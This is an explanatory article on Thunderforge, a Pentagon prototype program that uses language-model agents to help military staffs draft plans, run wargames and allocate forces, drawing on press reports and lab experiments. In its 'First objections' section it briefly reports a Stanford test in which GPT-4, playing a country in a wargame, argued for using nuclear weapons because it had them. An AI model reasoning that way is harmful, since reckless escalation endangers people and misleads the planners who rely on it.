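# Thunderforge and AI agents for military operational planning

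## Theater planning, language models and the Defense Innovation Unit

Thunderforge is a US military program to build artificial intelligence tools that help officers plan large operations. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025), runs it as a prototype project. Scale AI, a San Francisco company, leads the work with the defense company Anduril and with Microsoft. The first users are the planning staffs of two regional headquarters, Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. The tools use language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which the companies have set up to carry out several steps of a staff task on their own.

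### The two commands

A combatant command is a US headquarters that directs forces from all the services, either in one region of the world or for one function, such as transport or cyber operations. The Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip the troops, and the combatant commander decides how to use them. The commander answers to the president through the secretary of defense. Theater planning means deciding how one command would use all its forces together in its region, over weeks to years.

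Indo-Pacific Command has its headquarters in Hawaii and more than 375,000 personnel. Its area runs from the waters off the US West Coast to India's western border, and its main concern is China. In June 2026 the Pentagon changed the command's name back to U.S. Pacific Command, which it had used for over 70 years, according to U.S. Pacific Command (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reported that its boundaries stayed the same. The Thunderforge announcements predate the change and use the name Indo-Pacific Command.

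European Command, in Stuttgart, covers Europe, Russia, Turkey and the Caucasus. Its planners have worked mostly on Russia for decades. Its commander also commands NATO's forces in Europe, so many of its plans depend on what allied governments will agree to. In late 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), senior Pentagon officials were preparing a proposal to put European Command and the commands for the Middle East and Africa under a new U.S. International Command.

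### From a task to an order

Each command divides its staff into numbered sections, with the letter J for "joint". J2 handles intelligence, J3 runs current operations and J5 writes plans for the future. J1 (personnel), J4 (logistics) and J6 (communications) supply much of the detail. The role of J7 varies. At a combatant command, it handles operational planning and joint force development, according to *Why We Fight Jointly* (2026), a set of teaching slides from National Defense University. On the Joint Staff in Washington, J7 handles only joint force development, while J5 handles strategic plans and policy, according to *Joint Publication 5-0, Joint Planning* (Townsend, 2017). J7 sections commonly run the exercises in which a command rehearses its plans.

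Planners follow a seven-step process from Joint Publication 5-0, the US military's planning manual. A made-up task helps show what each step produces: a command must reinforce an allied island before an enemy fleet can cut it off.

*Initiation* starts when the president, the secretary of defense or the commander sees a need for a plan. J5 usually gathers a planning team from across the staff, though J3 may lead in a fast-moving crisis. The commander gives initial guidance and a timetable, and may send subordinate headquarters a warning order so they can start preparing.

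In *mission analysis* the team works out what the task requires. An order to "reinforce the island" implies opening a port, protecting the ships on the way and feeding the troops after they land, though it may not mention any of these. Planners list the facts they know, the limits on what they may do and the assumptions they need to continue, for example that a neighboring country will open its airfields. J2 describes the enemy's most likely and most dangerous moves. This step produces a mission statement of a sentence or two, a first version of the commander's intent, and each section's estimate of what its own field can support.

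*Course of action development* turns this into options. A course of action is a possible way to carry out the mission, detailed enough for a commander to compare it with others. One might send a small force by air at once, and another might send a larger force by sea ten days later. Each must be feasible with the available forces, acceptable in cost and risk, and different enough from the rest to give the commander a real choice. The team describes each option in a short statement and a sketch, with the forces it needs and a rough sequence of events.

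The next step is *wargaming*, in which the staff plays each course of action against likely enemy moves to find its weaknesses. Each turn consists of an action, a reaction and a counteraction. J2 officers normally play the enemy, J3 or J5 officers play their own side, and someone records what went wrong. Testing three friendly options against two enemy ones takes six games, so a staff short of time plays only the critical moments. Wargaming produces corrected courses of action, a timetable that coordinates the units' actions, and a list of the points at which the commander will have to make a decision. The staff also notes where it needs a branch, an alternative in case events unfold differently.

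In the *comparison* step, planners score the surviving options against criteria such as speed, risk and the burden on supply. Many staffs use a weighted table, multiplying each score by the importance of its criterion and adding up the results. The choice of weights can change which option comes out ahead. If the air option scores 3 for speed and 1 for supply, and the sea option scores 2 for each, they tie at 4 with equal weights. Doubling the weight on speed puts the air option ahead by 7 to 6, while doubling the weight on supply puts the sea option ahead by 6 to 5. This step produces a recommendation, and an officer who reads only the totals won't see how much it depends on the weights the staff chose.

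At *approval*, the commander picks an option, changes it, combines two or sends the team back for more work. For major plans, the secretary of defense also reviews the choice. *Plan or order development* then expands the approved option into a full document. J5 drafts the main text, the other sections write annexes on subjects such as intelligence, logistics and communications, and subordinate commands write their own supporting plans.

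The document can take several forms. A concept plan is an abbreviated plan that the staff would have to expand considerably before use. An operation plan is complete, with all its annexes and usually a dated schedule of which units move, from where, in what order and by what transport. Both prepare for something that may never happen. An operation order is a commander's instruction to subordinate commanders to carry out a particular operation. In a crisis, J3 often turns an existing plan into an order, which includes checking which of the plan's assumptions still hold.

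### Why it takes so long

A staff needs an enormous amount of information to plan well. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* lists unit readiness reports, the latest locations of potential targets, transport timetables, the loads that road bridges and seaports can bear, and stocks of everything from ammunition to spare parts. Much of this information sits in aging computer systems that cannot exchange data, so officers spend hundreds of hours pulling it together before they analyze anything. That figure is a journalist's description with no breakdown by command or step, so it gives a sense of scale but is a poor baseline for measuring improvement.

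Even with better data systems, planning would still be difficult because the parts of a plan depend on each other. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) places this kind of planning at the operational level, between national strategy and the single battle, where a staff must keep several efforts in step. Reinforcing one effort may win a local success but exhaust the force too early, while waiting saves strength but gives up the initiative. In the island example, losing one port changes the choice of ships, then the arrival dates, and then the days when aircraft must cover the landing. Someone has to follow each change through the whole plan and often get other headquarters or an ally to agree to it.

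In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that the present military staff system, which descends from a 200-year-old Napoleonic model, is too slow for modern war. They compare three designs for smaller staffs that use AI and favor one they call adaptive. In their view, such staffs produce better options faster than large ones, and AI already shortens some decisions from days to minutes. These claims call for some caution because Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI and the Pentagon's AI office paid for the work. There is also some tension in the proposal, since Jensen and Strohmeyer want human experts to verify the machine's recommendations and take over if networks fail, but a smaller staff has fewer people for either job.

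Software can probably save more time on gathering data and writing first drafts than on argument, approval and negotiation with allies, where the delays come from people who have the right to disagree.

### Language models, agents and simulations

A language model is an AI system that produces text in reply to a prompt. Its developers train it on large amounts of text by having it repeatedly predict the next word or part of a word and adjusting its internal numbers when the prediction is poor. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. The finished model writes one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from the likely continuations of the text so far. This makes it good at handling material that older software handled badly, such as free-form reports. Judging from earlier military experiments, Breaking Defense expected Thunderforge to use language models mainly to pull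 key details out of large numbers of documents and to draft planning papers for officers to review.

The same method explains the best-known fault of these systems, hallucination, in which a language model presents a false statement as fact. If a prompt asks for the load limit of a bridge and the model has no reliable figure, it may still produce a number, because a number usually follows such a question. The wrong figure will look just like a right one. Having the model work from records retrieved from a database reduces the problem, though it can still misread a record or mix two together.

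A chat assistant is a language model that answers one request at a time and leaves each next step to the user. An officer using one might ask for a summary of a port survey, read it, look up the missing crane capacities in another system, paste them in and ask for a comparison. An agent is a language model that has a goal, tools and memory, and chooses and carries out several steps on its own. The officer could tell an agent to find every port able to unload an armored brigade within ten days. The agent would search the surveys, query the database for crane capacities, do the arithmetic, search again for depth figures missing from two ports and write up a list. This saves the officer time, but the officer sees less of how the list was produced. Agents can also pass work to one another in a chain, which is called an agentic workflow.

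Unlike a language model, a physics-based simulation starts from equations and measured properties, such as a ship's speed and fuel use, an aircraft's weight or a radar's power. From these it computes, moment by moment, where each unit is, how much fuel it has left and which other units it can detect. A convoy at 20 knots needs 50 hours to cover 1,000 nautical miles, so a plan that allows less time will fail in the simulation. A radar's detection range grows with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly the target reflects the beam, so a ship with half the cross-section can still be detected at about 84 percent of the distance. Where chance plays a part, as in whether a missile hits, the software can run the same battle hundreds of times and report how often each outcome occurs.

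Such a simulation can show that a timetable is impossible or that an aircraft would run out of fuel. It cannot calculate whether a neighboring government will open its airfields or whether an enemy admiral will turn back. Analysts have to supply those as assumptions, and if they guess poorly, the result may be precise but wrong.

### How the Defense Innovation Unit buys technology

The secretary of defense set up the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) in Silicon Valley in 2015, at first to build ties with technology companies that did not normally sell to the military. It now finds commercial products that might solve a military problem, pays to test them, and tries to pass the successful ones to a service or command that will buy them in quantity. The fullest public account of how well this works is *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits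 federal programs for Congress. The report covers the agreements that the unit signed between fiscal years 2016 and 2023.

DIU's main purchasing method is the commercial solutions opening. DIU publishes a broad statement of a problem instead of the detailed requirements that begin an ordinary defense purchase. Companies have about ten days to answer, usually with a paper of up to five pages or a deck of up to 15 slides rather than a long written proposal. DIU invites the promising ones to pitch, then asks the best for full proposals and negotiates terms. For one project, a communications network linking military and commercial satellites, 132 companies or teams sent in ideas and nine agreements followed.

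The winner signs a prototype agreement, which is legally an "other transaction", a type of deal generally exempt from federal procurement regulations and the oversight that goes with them. The exemption spares a commercial company from setting up a special accounting system for the government. DIU expects a prototype to take 12 to 24 months. On that schedule, Thunderforge, which began in March 2025, would finish its prototype stage between March 2026 and March 2027.

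If DIU chose the company through competition and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may give the company a follow-on production contract without another competition. This makes a small prototype award valuable. It also means that rivals' only real chance to compete may come at the slide-deck stage, before anyone knows how well the product works.

DIU made 450 prototype awards in the period, and GAO reports that 62 led to production. The unit's own success rate of 51 percent is much higher because it counts only projects with at least one completed prototype. A prototype may not reach production even if the technology works, because the military customer may have no long-term money for it. Customers also supplied more than 90 percent of the funds for the prototypes.

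GAO criticized how the unit measures its progress. Of the five performance goals DIU set in its earlier years, only two had a number and a deadline. One was to award agreements within 60 to 90 days of receiving a company's proposal. DIU missed the 90-day limit in 85 percent of cases and took about 172 days on average. In 2023 DIU took on a larger aim, solving the military's most critical operational gaps, and planned to have measures for it by February 2024. Seven months after that date, officials told GAO that they still had none. DIU accepted GAO's recommendation to set goals and collect the evidence for them.

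Even the older measures, which counted days, partners, bidders and products that reached production, would be of little use in judging a planning tool. A command could buy a planning system and use it every day without anyone having established that its plans were better.

The unit has changed a good deal since the audit. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (2026) announced a new director, Owen West, and a more permanent status as a Pentagon "field activity", with its core mission unchanged. Michael (2026), the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a House subcommittee in May that DIU now came under his leadership, whereas under a December 2023 law its director had reported directly to the secretary of defense. In July, West told DefenseScoop (*DIU aims to reduce the military’s ‘cost per kill’*, 2026) that he was cutting seven technology portfolios to three. AI lost its own portfolio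 and is to be included in all the others. He also promised to publish scorecards on how fast DIU signs contracts, what it fields and how much it cuts costs, which would answer part of the auditors' complaint. He put most stress on the cost of each enemy killed, but it is hard to see how that measure would apply to planning software.

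## The 2024 request and the March 2025 contract

### Hopes and early experiments

Four months before the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) sought planning software, the Air Force was already considering using AI to play more wargames. In April 2024 Lt. Gen. David Harris, who led the office that develops the service's strategy and concepts, told an online audience about visiting an AI research program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Instead of getting three turns against an adversary, he said, he could "run thousands of iterations in one turn" and see, for example, whether a force did better in the northern sector than in the southern. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sees opportunities for AI to improve wargaming* (2024) also reports his interest in faster adjudication, which means deciding what happens when the two sides' moves meet.

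Simulating a game thousands of times would help a staff that has time to play only a few, but if the simulation relied on a poor guess about the enemy, every run would repeat it. The Air Force has since built a system called WarMatrix and first used it in a two-week wargame that ended on March 27, 2026. More than 150 people took part and played just over six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time. In the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), officials credited the system with faster scenario building and a better record of decisions, but gave no count of repeated runs.

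Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the Army Research Laboratory ran an early experiment on writing courses of action, described in *COA-GPT*. They connected two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 to a militarized version of the computer game StarCraft II. The prompt described the model as a commander's assistant and included about five sentences of doctrine, mostly the names of types of attack and defense, along with the mission, the terrain and the exact position of every unit on both sides. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective in the far corner of the map. The model gave each friendly unit one command for the whole battle, either to move to a point and fight whatever it met or to attack a particular enemy.

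A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit that died or retreated over a bridge. GPT-4 wrote its plans in seconds. Goecks and Waytowich tested five plans from each version of the system, running each plan ten times. The plans that GPT-4 wrote from text alone, with no human help, scored higher on average than those of earlier AI programs, the best of which had needed 112,000 practice battles. The top version of the system scored 3.4 percent below a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

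Several features of the test limit what can be concluded from that small gap. The plans improved after the researchers gave the model two fixed pieces of advice. The second told it which unit to send to one of the bridges and how to split most of the others against the enemy artillery, so part of the final plan came from a person. The enemy was the game's default program, which held fixed positions and flew one patrol route. Friendly forces also lost more units under the model's plans than under any other method, which Goecks and Waytowich thought might be because the model gave each unit only one order at the start. The human expert could change orders throughout the battle, so in that respect the comparison favored the human.

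In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Italian army major Vincenzo Gallitelli (2025) objected to the scoring. He compared it to the body counts of the Vietnam War, when American units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors and the totals were a poor measure of who was winning. The points system leaves out harm to civilians, morale and the confusion of real combat, and the simulation assumes that the planner knows where everyone is. He still saw an advantage in speed, because a staff usually has time to evaluate two or three courses of action and such a system could offer dozens. However, the simulation is a limited guide to theater planning, because a river crossing by 16 units involves no ports, allied governments or supply lines.

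### What DIU asked for

DIU published its request, "Generative AI for Joint Planning", on Friday, August 23, 2024. MeriTalk reported the date, and Defense Daily reported that the request came out on a Friday evening. Companies had until September 6 to respond, a two-week period that included Labor Day.

Generative AI is software that creates text, images or other content from a prompt. DIU wanted it to "augment human planners and command staff" by processing information quickly, drafting documents and helping to generate options. DefenseScoop's *DIU wants to buy generative AI tech for Thunderforge initiative* gives most of the list, which follows the planning steps fairly closely.

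The software had to take in and summarize large volumes of material in many formats and find key insights, patterns and relationships in it. An officer can check a summary against the original document, but checking a pattern that runs across thousands of reports would require reading a large share of them.

DIU also wanted drafts of operation plans, concept plans and operation orders. An operation order directs forces to carry out an operation, so the request already went beyond contingency planning.

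DIU wanted software that could quickly generate courses of action within set limits, run "automated wargaming of courses of action against likely adversary actions", and then compare the advantages, disadvantages and risks of each one. MeriTalk also lists sensitivity analysis, which means changing one assumption or weight at a time to see whether the answer changes. In the earlier example of an air option and a sea option that tied at 4 points each, this would have shown the commander that the choice depended entirely on the weights. Sensitivity analysis may be the most useful item on the list because it helps an officer question a recommendation.

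The software had to let staff easily review, modify, refine and compare its products. According to Stars and Stripes (2025), DIU also listed audit trails that let someone trace where the AI's recommendations came from. Smith (2024), in *DIU Seeking Gen AI Solutions to Accelerate, Enhance DOD Joint Planning*, reported that DIU also wanted the tools to serve the commander's objectives, protect operational security and verify the accuracy of what the AI supplied. A buyer can confirm fairly quickly that an editing screen or an audit trail exists, but verified accuracy is much harder to deliver because hallucinations can look convincing.

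The tools also had to adapt to networks that an enemy had jammed or cut, or that worked only some of the time. Large language models usually run in data centers, so a headquarters that loses its connection also loses access to the model unless it keeps a copy, probably a smaller one, on its own machines.

### Who could compete, and for what

The security conditions must have narrowed the field considerably. DIU wanted companies that had experience on classified networks, authorization to work on them, and employees cleared for top secret and "sensitive compartmented" information, a category that protects intelligence sources and methods. It preferred companies whose products already ran at Impact Level 6 or higher, the Pentagon's rating for cloud systems that hold secret information, or had an equivalent approval. No company could obtain these clearances and approvals in two weeks. A newcomer's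 realistic option was to bid jointly with a company that already had them, which DIU allowed.

DIU said it would favor products with a proven ability to improve planning, according to CDO Magazine's *US Defense Innovation Unit Seeks GenAI to Enhance Military Planning* (2024). It also wanted explainable and traceable results, a good fit with existing or future planning systems, and clear methods for testing the AI and establishing trust in it. Proven ability was a demanding standard in the summer of 2024, when the published evidence included experiments like COA-GPT, which was tested in a computer game against a scripted enemy.

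As with other DIU agreements, a successful prototype could lead to a production contract. DIU told bidders that this later contract could be "significantly larger" than the first because one or more organizations in the department could use it. For a company that expected language models to spread through every headquarters, the prototype might have been worth winning at a loss.

### The award of March 5, 2025

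DIU and Scale AI announced the award on March 5, 2025, 180 days after the deadline for responses. That is close to the 172-day average government auditors had found for DIU's agreements and about twice DIU's own 90-day limit. However, the parties may have signed before the announcement.

Scale leads the team and supplies what DIU called "agentic applications", along with its experience in testing generative AI. Microsoft supplies language models. Anduril's role is to build Scale's language-model software into Lattice, which Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) describes as infrastructure for modeling and simulation. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* describes Lattice as a system that combines data from drones and other sensors. The difference matters to a planner, who can use sensor data to see where a ship is today and a simulation to test whether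 it could arrive in time next month.

DIU chose Indo-Pacific Command and European Command as the first users. It already had staff working at both headquarters, and Indo-Pacific Command had started using language models without Thunderforge. In February 2025 its commander, Adm. Samuel Paparo, called the command "an AI-enabled headquarters" and said that a language model was helping commanders make decisions, not replacing them. Perez reported in MeriTalk that Peter Andrysiak, European Command's chief of staff, called Thunderforge a next step in efforts to bring together data from across the theater.

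Two months later Doug Beck, then DIU's director, told a House subcommittee that the design accounted for the needs the two commands shared and the needs specific to each. He also promised demonstrations with both commands at major exercises (*Prepared Remarks by Douglas A. Beck*, whose cover misprints the year as 2024).

DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* lists three planned uses. Campaign development means arranging a series of operations to achieve a larger aim. Theater-wide resource allocation means deciding which parts of the region get scarce ships, aircraft, munitions and transport. Strategic assessment means judging how the wider situation is changing and whether the command's actions are having the intended effect.

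Allocation is probably the easiest of the three to test, since planners can compare the software's answer with the known numbers of ships and tons of cargo. A strategic assessment may take years to prove right or wrong, and even then people will argue about what caused the outcome.

DIU planned to extend the system to the other combatant commands if it met expectations. Neither DefenseScoop nor Perez reported what those expectations were.

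### Disputed details

No official source gave the price. Scale refused to share it and DIU did not answer the question, according to The Washington Times (2025). The description "multimillion-dollar" comes from one anonymous source in a CNBC report, which NBC San Diego published as *Scale AI announces multimillion-dollar defense deal*. Futurism, a technology news site, repeated the description citing CNBC, so its report is not independent confirmation.

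Even if the source was right that the Thunderforge award was "multimillion-dollar", it could have been quite ordinary in size for DIU. Beck told Congress that DIU had awarded 81 prototype contracts worth a total of $403.8 million in fiscal year 2024, an average of about $5 million each.

Accounts of the partners also differ. Stars and Stripes reported that Scale would use AI tools from both Microsoft and Google. Scale AI's announcement named only Anduril and Microsoft, as part of a larger team of "global technology partners". Breaking Defense took this to mean that there were other subcontractors the company and DIU had not yet disclosed, so Google could have been one of them. Accounts of the models differ too. Breaking Defense wrote that both Microsoft and Scale had developed the language models for the project, whereas Scale described Microsoft as the supplier of the models and its own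 contribution more loosely as "LLM capability". A company can provide that by adapting someone else's model, so the two descriptions may be compatible.

Scale called Thunderforge the department's "flagship program" for AI in planning and operations, while Breaking Defense described it as one of many projects in a much larger effort to link US and allied forces through AI and shared data. The second description better fits a prototype for two headquarters at an undisclosed price.

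### From generative AI to agents

Most of the tasks stayed the same between the August 2024 request and the March 2025 contract. Scale and DIU told Breaking Defense that the tools would automate many traditional staff processes, help draft plans, and run AI wargames of alternative courses of action, at several levels of classification. A reader of the request would have expected all of this except the broad phrase about staff processes.

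The term for the software changed the most. In the passages that the trade press quoted from the request, DIU wrote about generative AI, draft products and options. In March, as Perez reported, it promised AI agents that would play through wargames and planning scenarios and then improve the proposed courses of action. Scale AI went further and called Thunderforge the department's "first foray" into putting AI agents into military workflows.

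The difference could be large in practice, because agents that play a wargame and then revise the plan make some intermediate decisions that an officer would otherwise make. Nobody outside the project could tell from the announcements how many decisions that would be, and the word "agent" was little guide because it had become fashionable by then.

DIU also promised "interactive agent-based wargaming", and "agent" has an older meaning in simulation, where an "agent-based" model has many simple programmed actors that follow rules, with no language model involved. Two months after the award, Beck described Thunderforge to Congress as "generative AI-enabled capabilities" for planning, much as DIU had in 2024.

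Speed also became more prominent. In the request, DIU had paired it with "maintaining rigor and human judgment". In March, Beck wrote of responding to challenges "at machine speed", and Bryce Goodman, the contractor who led the program for DIU, complained of a "fundamental mismatch" between the pace of modern war and the military's ability to respond. NBC San Diego counted eight references to speed in DIU's release and said that Scale had mentioned human oversight but DIU had not highlighted it.

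Dan Tadross, a former Marine who ran Scale's federal work, told Stars and Stripes that US military planning had "not evolved since Napoleon". Jensen and Strohmeyer made a similar argument about military staffs, and Strohmeyer also works for Scale. The claim helps Scale sell a replacement for current planning methods, but it leaves out the planning manuals and computer models that staffs have adopted since Napoleon.

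### First objections

In *Pentagon Signs Deal to “Deploy AI Agents for Military Use”*, Victor Tangermann of Futurism doubted that the technology was ready. He warned that a hallucination could throw an operation into chaos and that giving an AI system agency was a considerable step beyond using a language model. He also mentioned a Stanford test in which GPT-4 played a country in a wargame and argued for using nuclear weapons because it had them. That test is much more relevant to the wargames Thunderforge was going to run than to drafting documents for officers to correct. Software that plays an unrealistically aggressive enemy could push a staff toward the wrong plan without anyone noticing a false statement.

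Ashley Deeks, a law professor, was more concerned about the people using the tools. She told Quartz she hoped the Pentagon was considering how to train them against "excessive automation bias" (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) when their own experience suggested otherwise.

Arms control advocates objected more broadly that people must keep direct control of weapons. Tadross answered that Thunderforge was for planning and strategizing and would not support front-line soldiers deciding whether to use weapons. This answers only part of the objection, because a campaign plan settles where forces go and often what they attack. A mistake in the plan can still reach the front line, though officers have more time and more chances to catch it.

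Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, questioned whether anyone can draw such a line. Speaking about military AI deals in general, she said that even summaries of social media posts could be one step away from harm, because they might help to identify and kill enemy fighters. She also pointed out that a company cannot see how a military customer uses its product after handing it over. This second concern applies especially to Thunderforge, which was to run on classified networks that outsiders cannot see.

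The builders' main reply was that the agents would work "always under human oversight", in Scale AI's words. Scale did not define oversight in its announcement, so it could mean that an officer approves every step of an agent's work or reads only the finished plan. DIU had been more specific in its request, asking for editing tools, comparisons and audit trails. Craig Martell, the Pentagon's former chief AI officer, had told The Washington Times in 2024 that he no longer believed a human could be in the loop, approving each step, for every autonomous decision.

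## How the 2025 design moved from chat assistant to linked agents

The March 2025 announcements promised agents but barely explained how they would divide a planner's work. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, published a fuller account later that year, and beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* reproduces a long passage from it. Several agents would examine a war plan in parallel, each from the perspective of a different military domain, and flag weaknesses that human planners had missed. Scale AI described each agent as a digital staff officer that could draw on a range of models. Scale's Dan Tadross said the agents would combine their analyses into one view for planners to consider.

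In that account, the agents mostly criticize plans that people have written. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War*, published in January 2026, gives them a larger role. Its case study, "Agentic Planning", describes Thunderforge's aim as helping with steps that take expertise and judgment, such as developing courses of action. Scale wrote that the project does not focus on speeding up paperwork, because language models already handle staff estimates and warning orders easily.

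This is a noticeable change of emphasis from DIU's 2024 request, which included draft plans and orders. Breaking Defense had also expected drafting to be a main job of the language models. A poor course of action can do more harm than a poor criticism, because it can shape everything the staff does afterward, while an officer can dismiss the criticism in a few minutes.

### Why several agents

Scale AI acknowledged that the earlier chat assistants sped up some work, but only modestly. It said they often produced "walls of text" instead of something a headquarters could act on, and that users had trouble finding out why an answer was wrong. Scale concedes that agents have the same weaknesses but argues that good design, checking and testing can manage them better.

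The company describes an agent as working in a cycle of interpreting the situation, taking an action, observing the result and updating its approach. A central coordinator passes tasks to specialized agents and gives each one only the access its task requires. This limit is important on a classified network, where an agent that checks fuel does not need to read reports from spies.

Specialization also lets developers give a logistics agent a short set of instructions and a few databases, and test it separately from the others. They can use different models for different jobs, and Scale expects future systems to combine large language models with many smaller custom models. But specialization also requires more handoffs between agents, and details can be lost at any of them. If all the agents use the same underlying model, they may miss the same things, so agreement among five agents is weaker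 evidence than agreement among five officers.

Neither Scale nor DIU has published a list of Thunderforge's agents or an example of the messages they exchange. A much smaller project shows more clearly how such a team of agents works.

### ASCEND, a team of three

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research center, built an agent system called ASCEND to plan drone flights. The project began as a planner for search and rescue missions that would follow regional regulations. The laboratory first planned to use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the language model answers. It later switched to agents, which can retrieve more information partway through a task.

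ASCEND divided flight planning into three steps: retrieving information on the weather, no-fly zones and adversary positions; reasoning about it in light of the flight's purpose; and generating a route. A researcher agent searched the knowledge base, a mission planner agent produced the flight plan, and a manager agent directed the other two and reported when the task was complete.

To test the agents, the team asked them to plan a continuous flight from Biggs Airfield in Texas to the Rio Grande, along the river for seven miles, and back. The route had to stay inside US borders and keep a set distance from nonmilitary airports and their traffic. According to the laboratory, the agents found the most direct route that avoided the no-fly zones and stayed within the altitude limits, and drew it on a map. In October 2025, the team moved the work to a program sponsored by the Federal Aviation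 Administration, to create new aircraft routes.

Planning one route is a small test, but unlike a theater plan, the answer can be checked by anyone with a map and the rules. The more useful finding for Thunderforge may be about the size of the language model. Daniel Stabile, who worked on ASCEND, first tried a small, cheap and fast model and could not get it to plan missions at all. A larger, slower and more expensive one worked. A headquarters that an enemy has cut off from its data center may have only a small model. If Stabile's experience carries over, the agents could fail when the staff is busiest.

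### One ship with a chat assistant

The following example, including all its numbers, is invented to show what agents add to a planner's work. Suppose an officer needs a destroyer at a launch position within six days. The position is 2,500 nautical miles from port, and the ship carries enough fuel for 4,000 miles at 20 knots. The command requires it to keep a quarter of that fuel, or 1,000 miles' worth, in reserve. The mission calls for 24 missiles.

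The officer gives a chat assistant the distance and the fuel figure and asks whether the ship can make the trip. The assistant correctly answers that it can, in 125 hours, with fuel for 1,500 miles left on arrival. The officer asks for a paragraph for the draft plan, gets a good one and moves on to the next ship.

But the destroyer also has to return, and the round trip is 5,000 miles, 1,000 more than its fuel allows. The plan includes no refueling. The officer had asked only about the outbound trip. The assistant also could not have known that some of the ship's missile launchers were broken, because that information was in a maintenance log the officer had not opened.

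A good 2026 language model would probably mention the return trip without being asked, and might well suggest checking the launchers. The officer would still have to find the log, copy the relevant part into the chat, read the answer and carry it over to the next question. This is a nuisance for one ship, but an officer with 60 ships and a deadline will not get to some of the checks.

### The same ship with agents

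With agents, the officer states the whole intent at the start, which is to put the ship at the launch position within six days with 24 missiles ready, then bring it back to reload. Stars and Stripes described a similar use for Thunderforge, in which commanders ask for recommendations on how to move resources around a region most efficiently.

The coordinator divides the request into questions about the route, fuel, weapons and enemy threats, and sends each one to a different agent, which then retrieves data. The weapons agent finds 30 loaded launch cells in the ship's records, but the maintenance log lists eight of them as faulty. That leaves 22 usable missiles, two short of the requirement.

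The logistics agent adds up the round trip, finds the missing refueling, and can work out where it has to happen. The ship can sail 3,000 miles on a full load of fuel without using its reserve. A single refueling therefore has to come between miles 2,000 and 3,000 of the voyage, or the ship will dip into its reserve before reaching port. Since the launch position is at mile 2,500, the tanker must meet the destroyer within 500 miles of it. The intelligence agent uses threat reports to determine that those waters are within range of enemy missiles, which makes them a bad place for a slow tanker.

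Neither finding is enough for a usable plan, so the agents have to combine them. One possible draft puts the tanker 1,500 miles from port, where it is safer because it is 1,000 miles short of the launch position. The destroyer refuels there on the way out and again on the way back, at mile 3,500, so it never sails more than 2,000 miles between refuelings. For the missiles, the draft lets the officer choose whether to repair two launch cells before departure, add a second ship, or accept a smaller strike.

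If the ship can reload only in port and the job takes two days, it needs 125 hours to return, 48 to reload and 125 to sail out again, so more than 12 days pass between strikes, even without the refueling stops. If another part of the campaign plan assumes a second strike from this ship after ten days, the staff must change one of the two parts.

A spreadsheet with a round-trip formula would also have caught the fuel shortage, and much more cheaply. The launcher fault and the conflict between the fuel and threat reports are stronger arguments for agents, because a technician may have recorded the fault in free text and no staff section would see the conflict in its own data. The method still depends on how the coordinator first divides the work. If it assigns no agent to check the launchers, none will open the maintenance log, and the system will repeat the officer's mistake.

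### Turning a draft into a simulation

The draft is still only text and arithmetic. To test it against an enemy, the staff needs a simulation, which requires structured inputs rather than English prose: starting positions, waypoints, speeds, fuel loads, sensors, weapons and rules for how each side's units behave.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) has published the clearest description of this step. Its GenWar system connects a language model to AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling, which the US military commonly uses to simulate weapons and battles. Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* reports that a team of specialists often needs a month or more to set up one AFSIM scenario. Kelly Diaz, an APL manager, said she still could not do anything with AFSIM after a week of training.

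In GenWar, the user describes the scenario in ordinary language, the language model translates it into AFSIM inputs, and AFSIM calculates what happens. The language model may still generate false details, but the simulation rejects inputs that break its physical rules. Andrew Mara of APL gave the example of a model that lands 16 aircraft on the moon.

In the ship example, AFSIM could reject a fuel load larger than the destroyer's tanks can hold. It would have no basis for rejecting a tanker placed in the wrong stretch of navigable ocean, so someone must still compare the inputs with the plan.

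Johns Hopkins APL has also tried using the language model for more than translation. Normally an analyst writes down how each platform should behave, codes this into AFSIM, studies the output and tries again. The laboratory reported in *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) that a language model could take the analyst's place in this loop. Its test scenario had two friendly players and one enemy player, and a person or a language model could play any of the three. Bob Chalmers, the technical lead, compared the aim to a commander who asks officers for three plans and has them play the plans out, except that the AI would work through thousands of variations.

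By October the laboratory was turning this work into a product. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) described computer players in GenWar Sim that suggest moves and try them out. It used the future tense, so the feature was probably not yet ready for ordinary users.

The claims about speed measure different things. Breaking Defense wrote of turning words into simulation inputs in minutes instead of months, while Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative Wargaming* promises whole wargames in days instead of months. APL said its team had, by March 2025, already demonstrated that it could get a new scenario running in less than two weeks. That is a solid improvement over a month or more of specialist work, but modest compared with those claims.

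APL's second tool, the Strategic AI Gaming Engine (SAGE), replaces the people in a policy game, such as a simulated National Security Council meeting, with chatbots. They can play advisers, foreign governments, enemy leaders or the umpire who decides how the two sides' plans turn out. Breaking Defense reports that if chatbots play every role, a user could run hundreds of games in days and look for patterns, though the results currently tend to "go off the rails".

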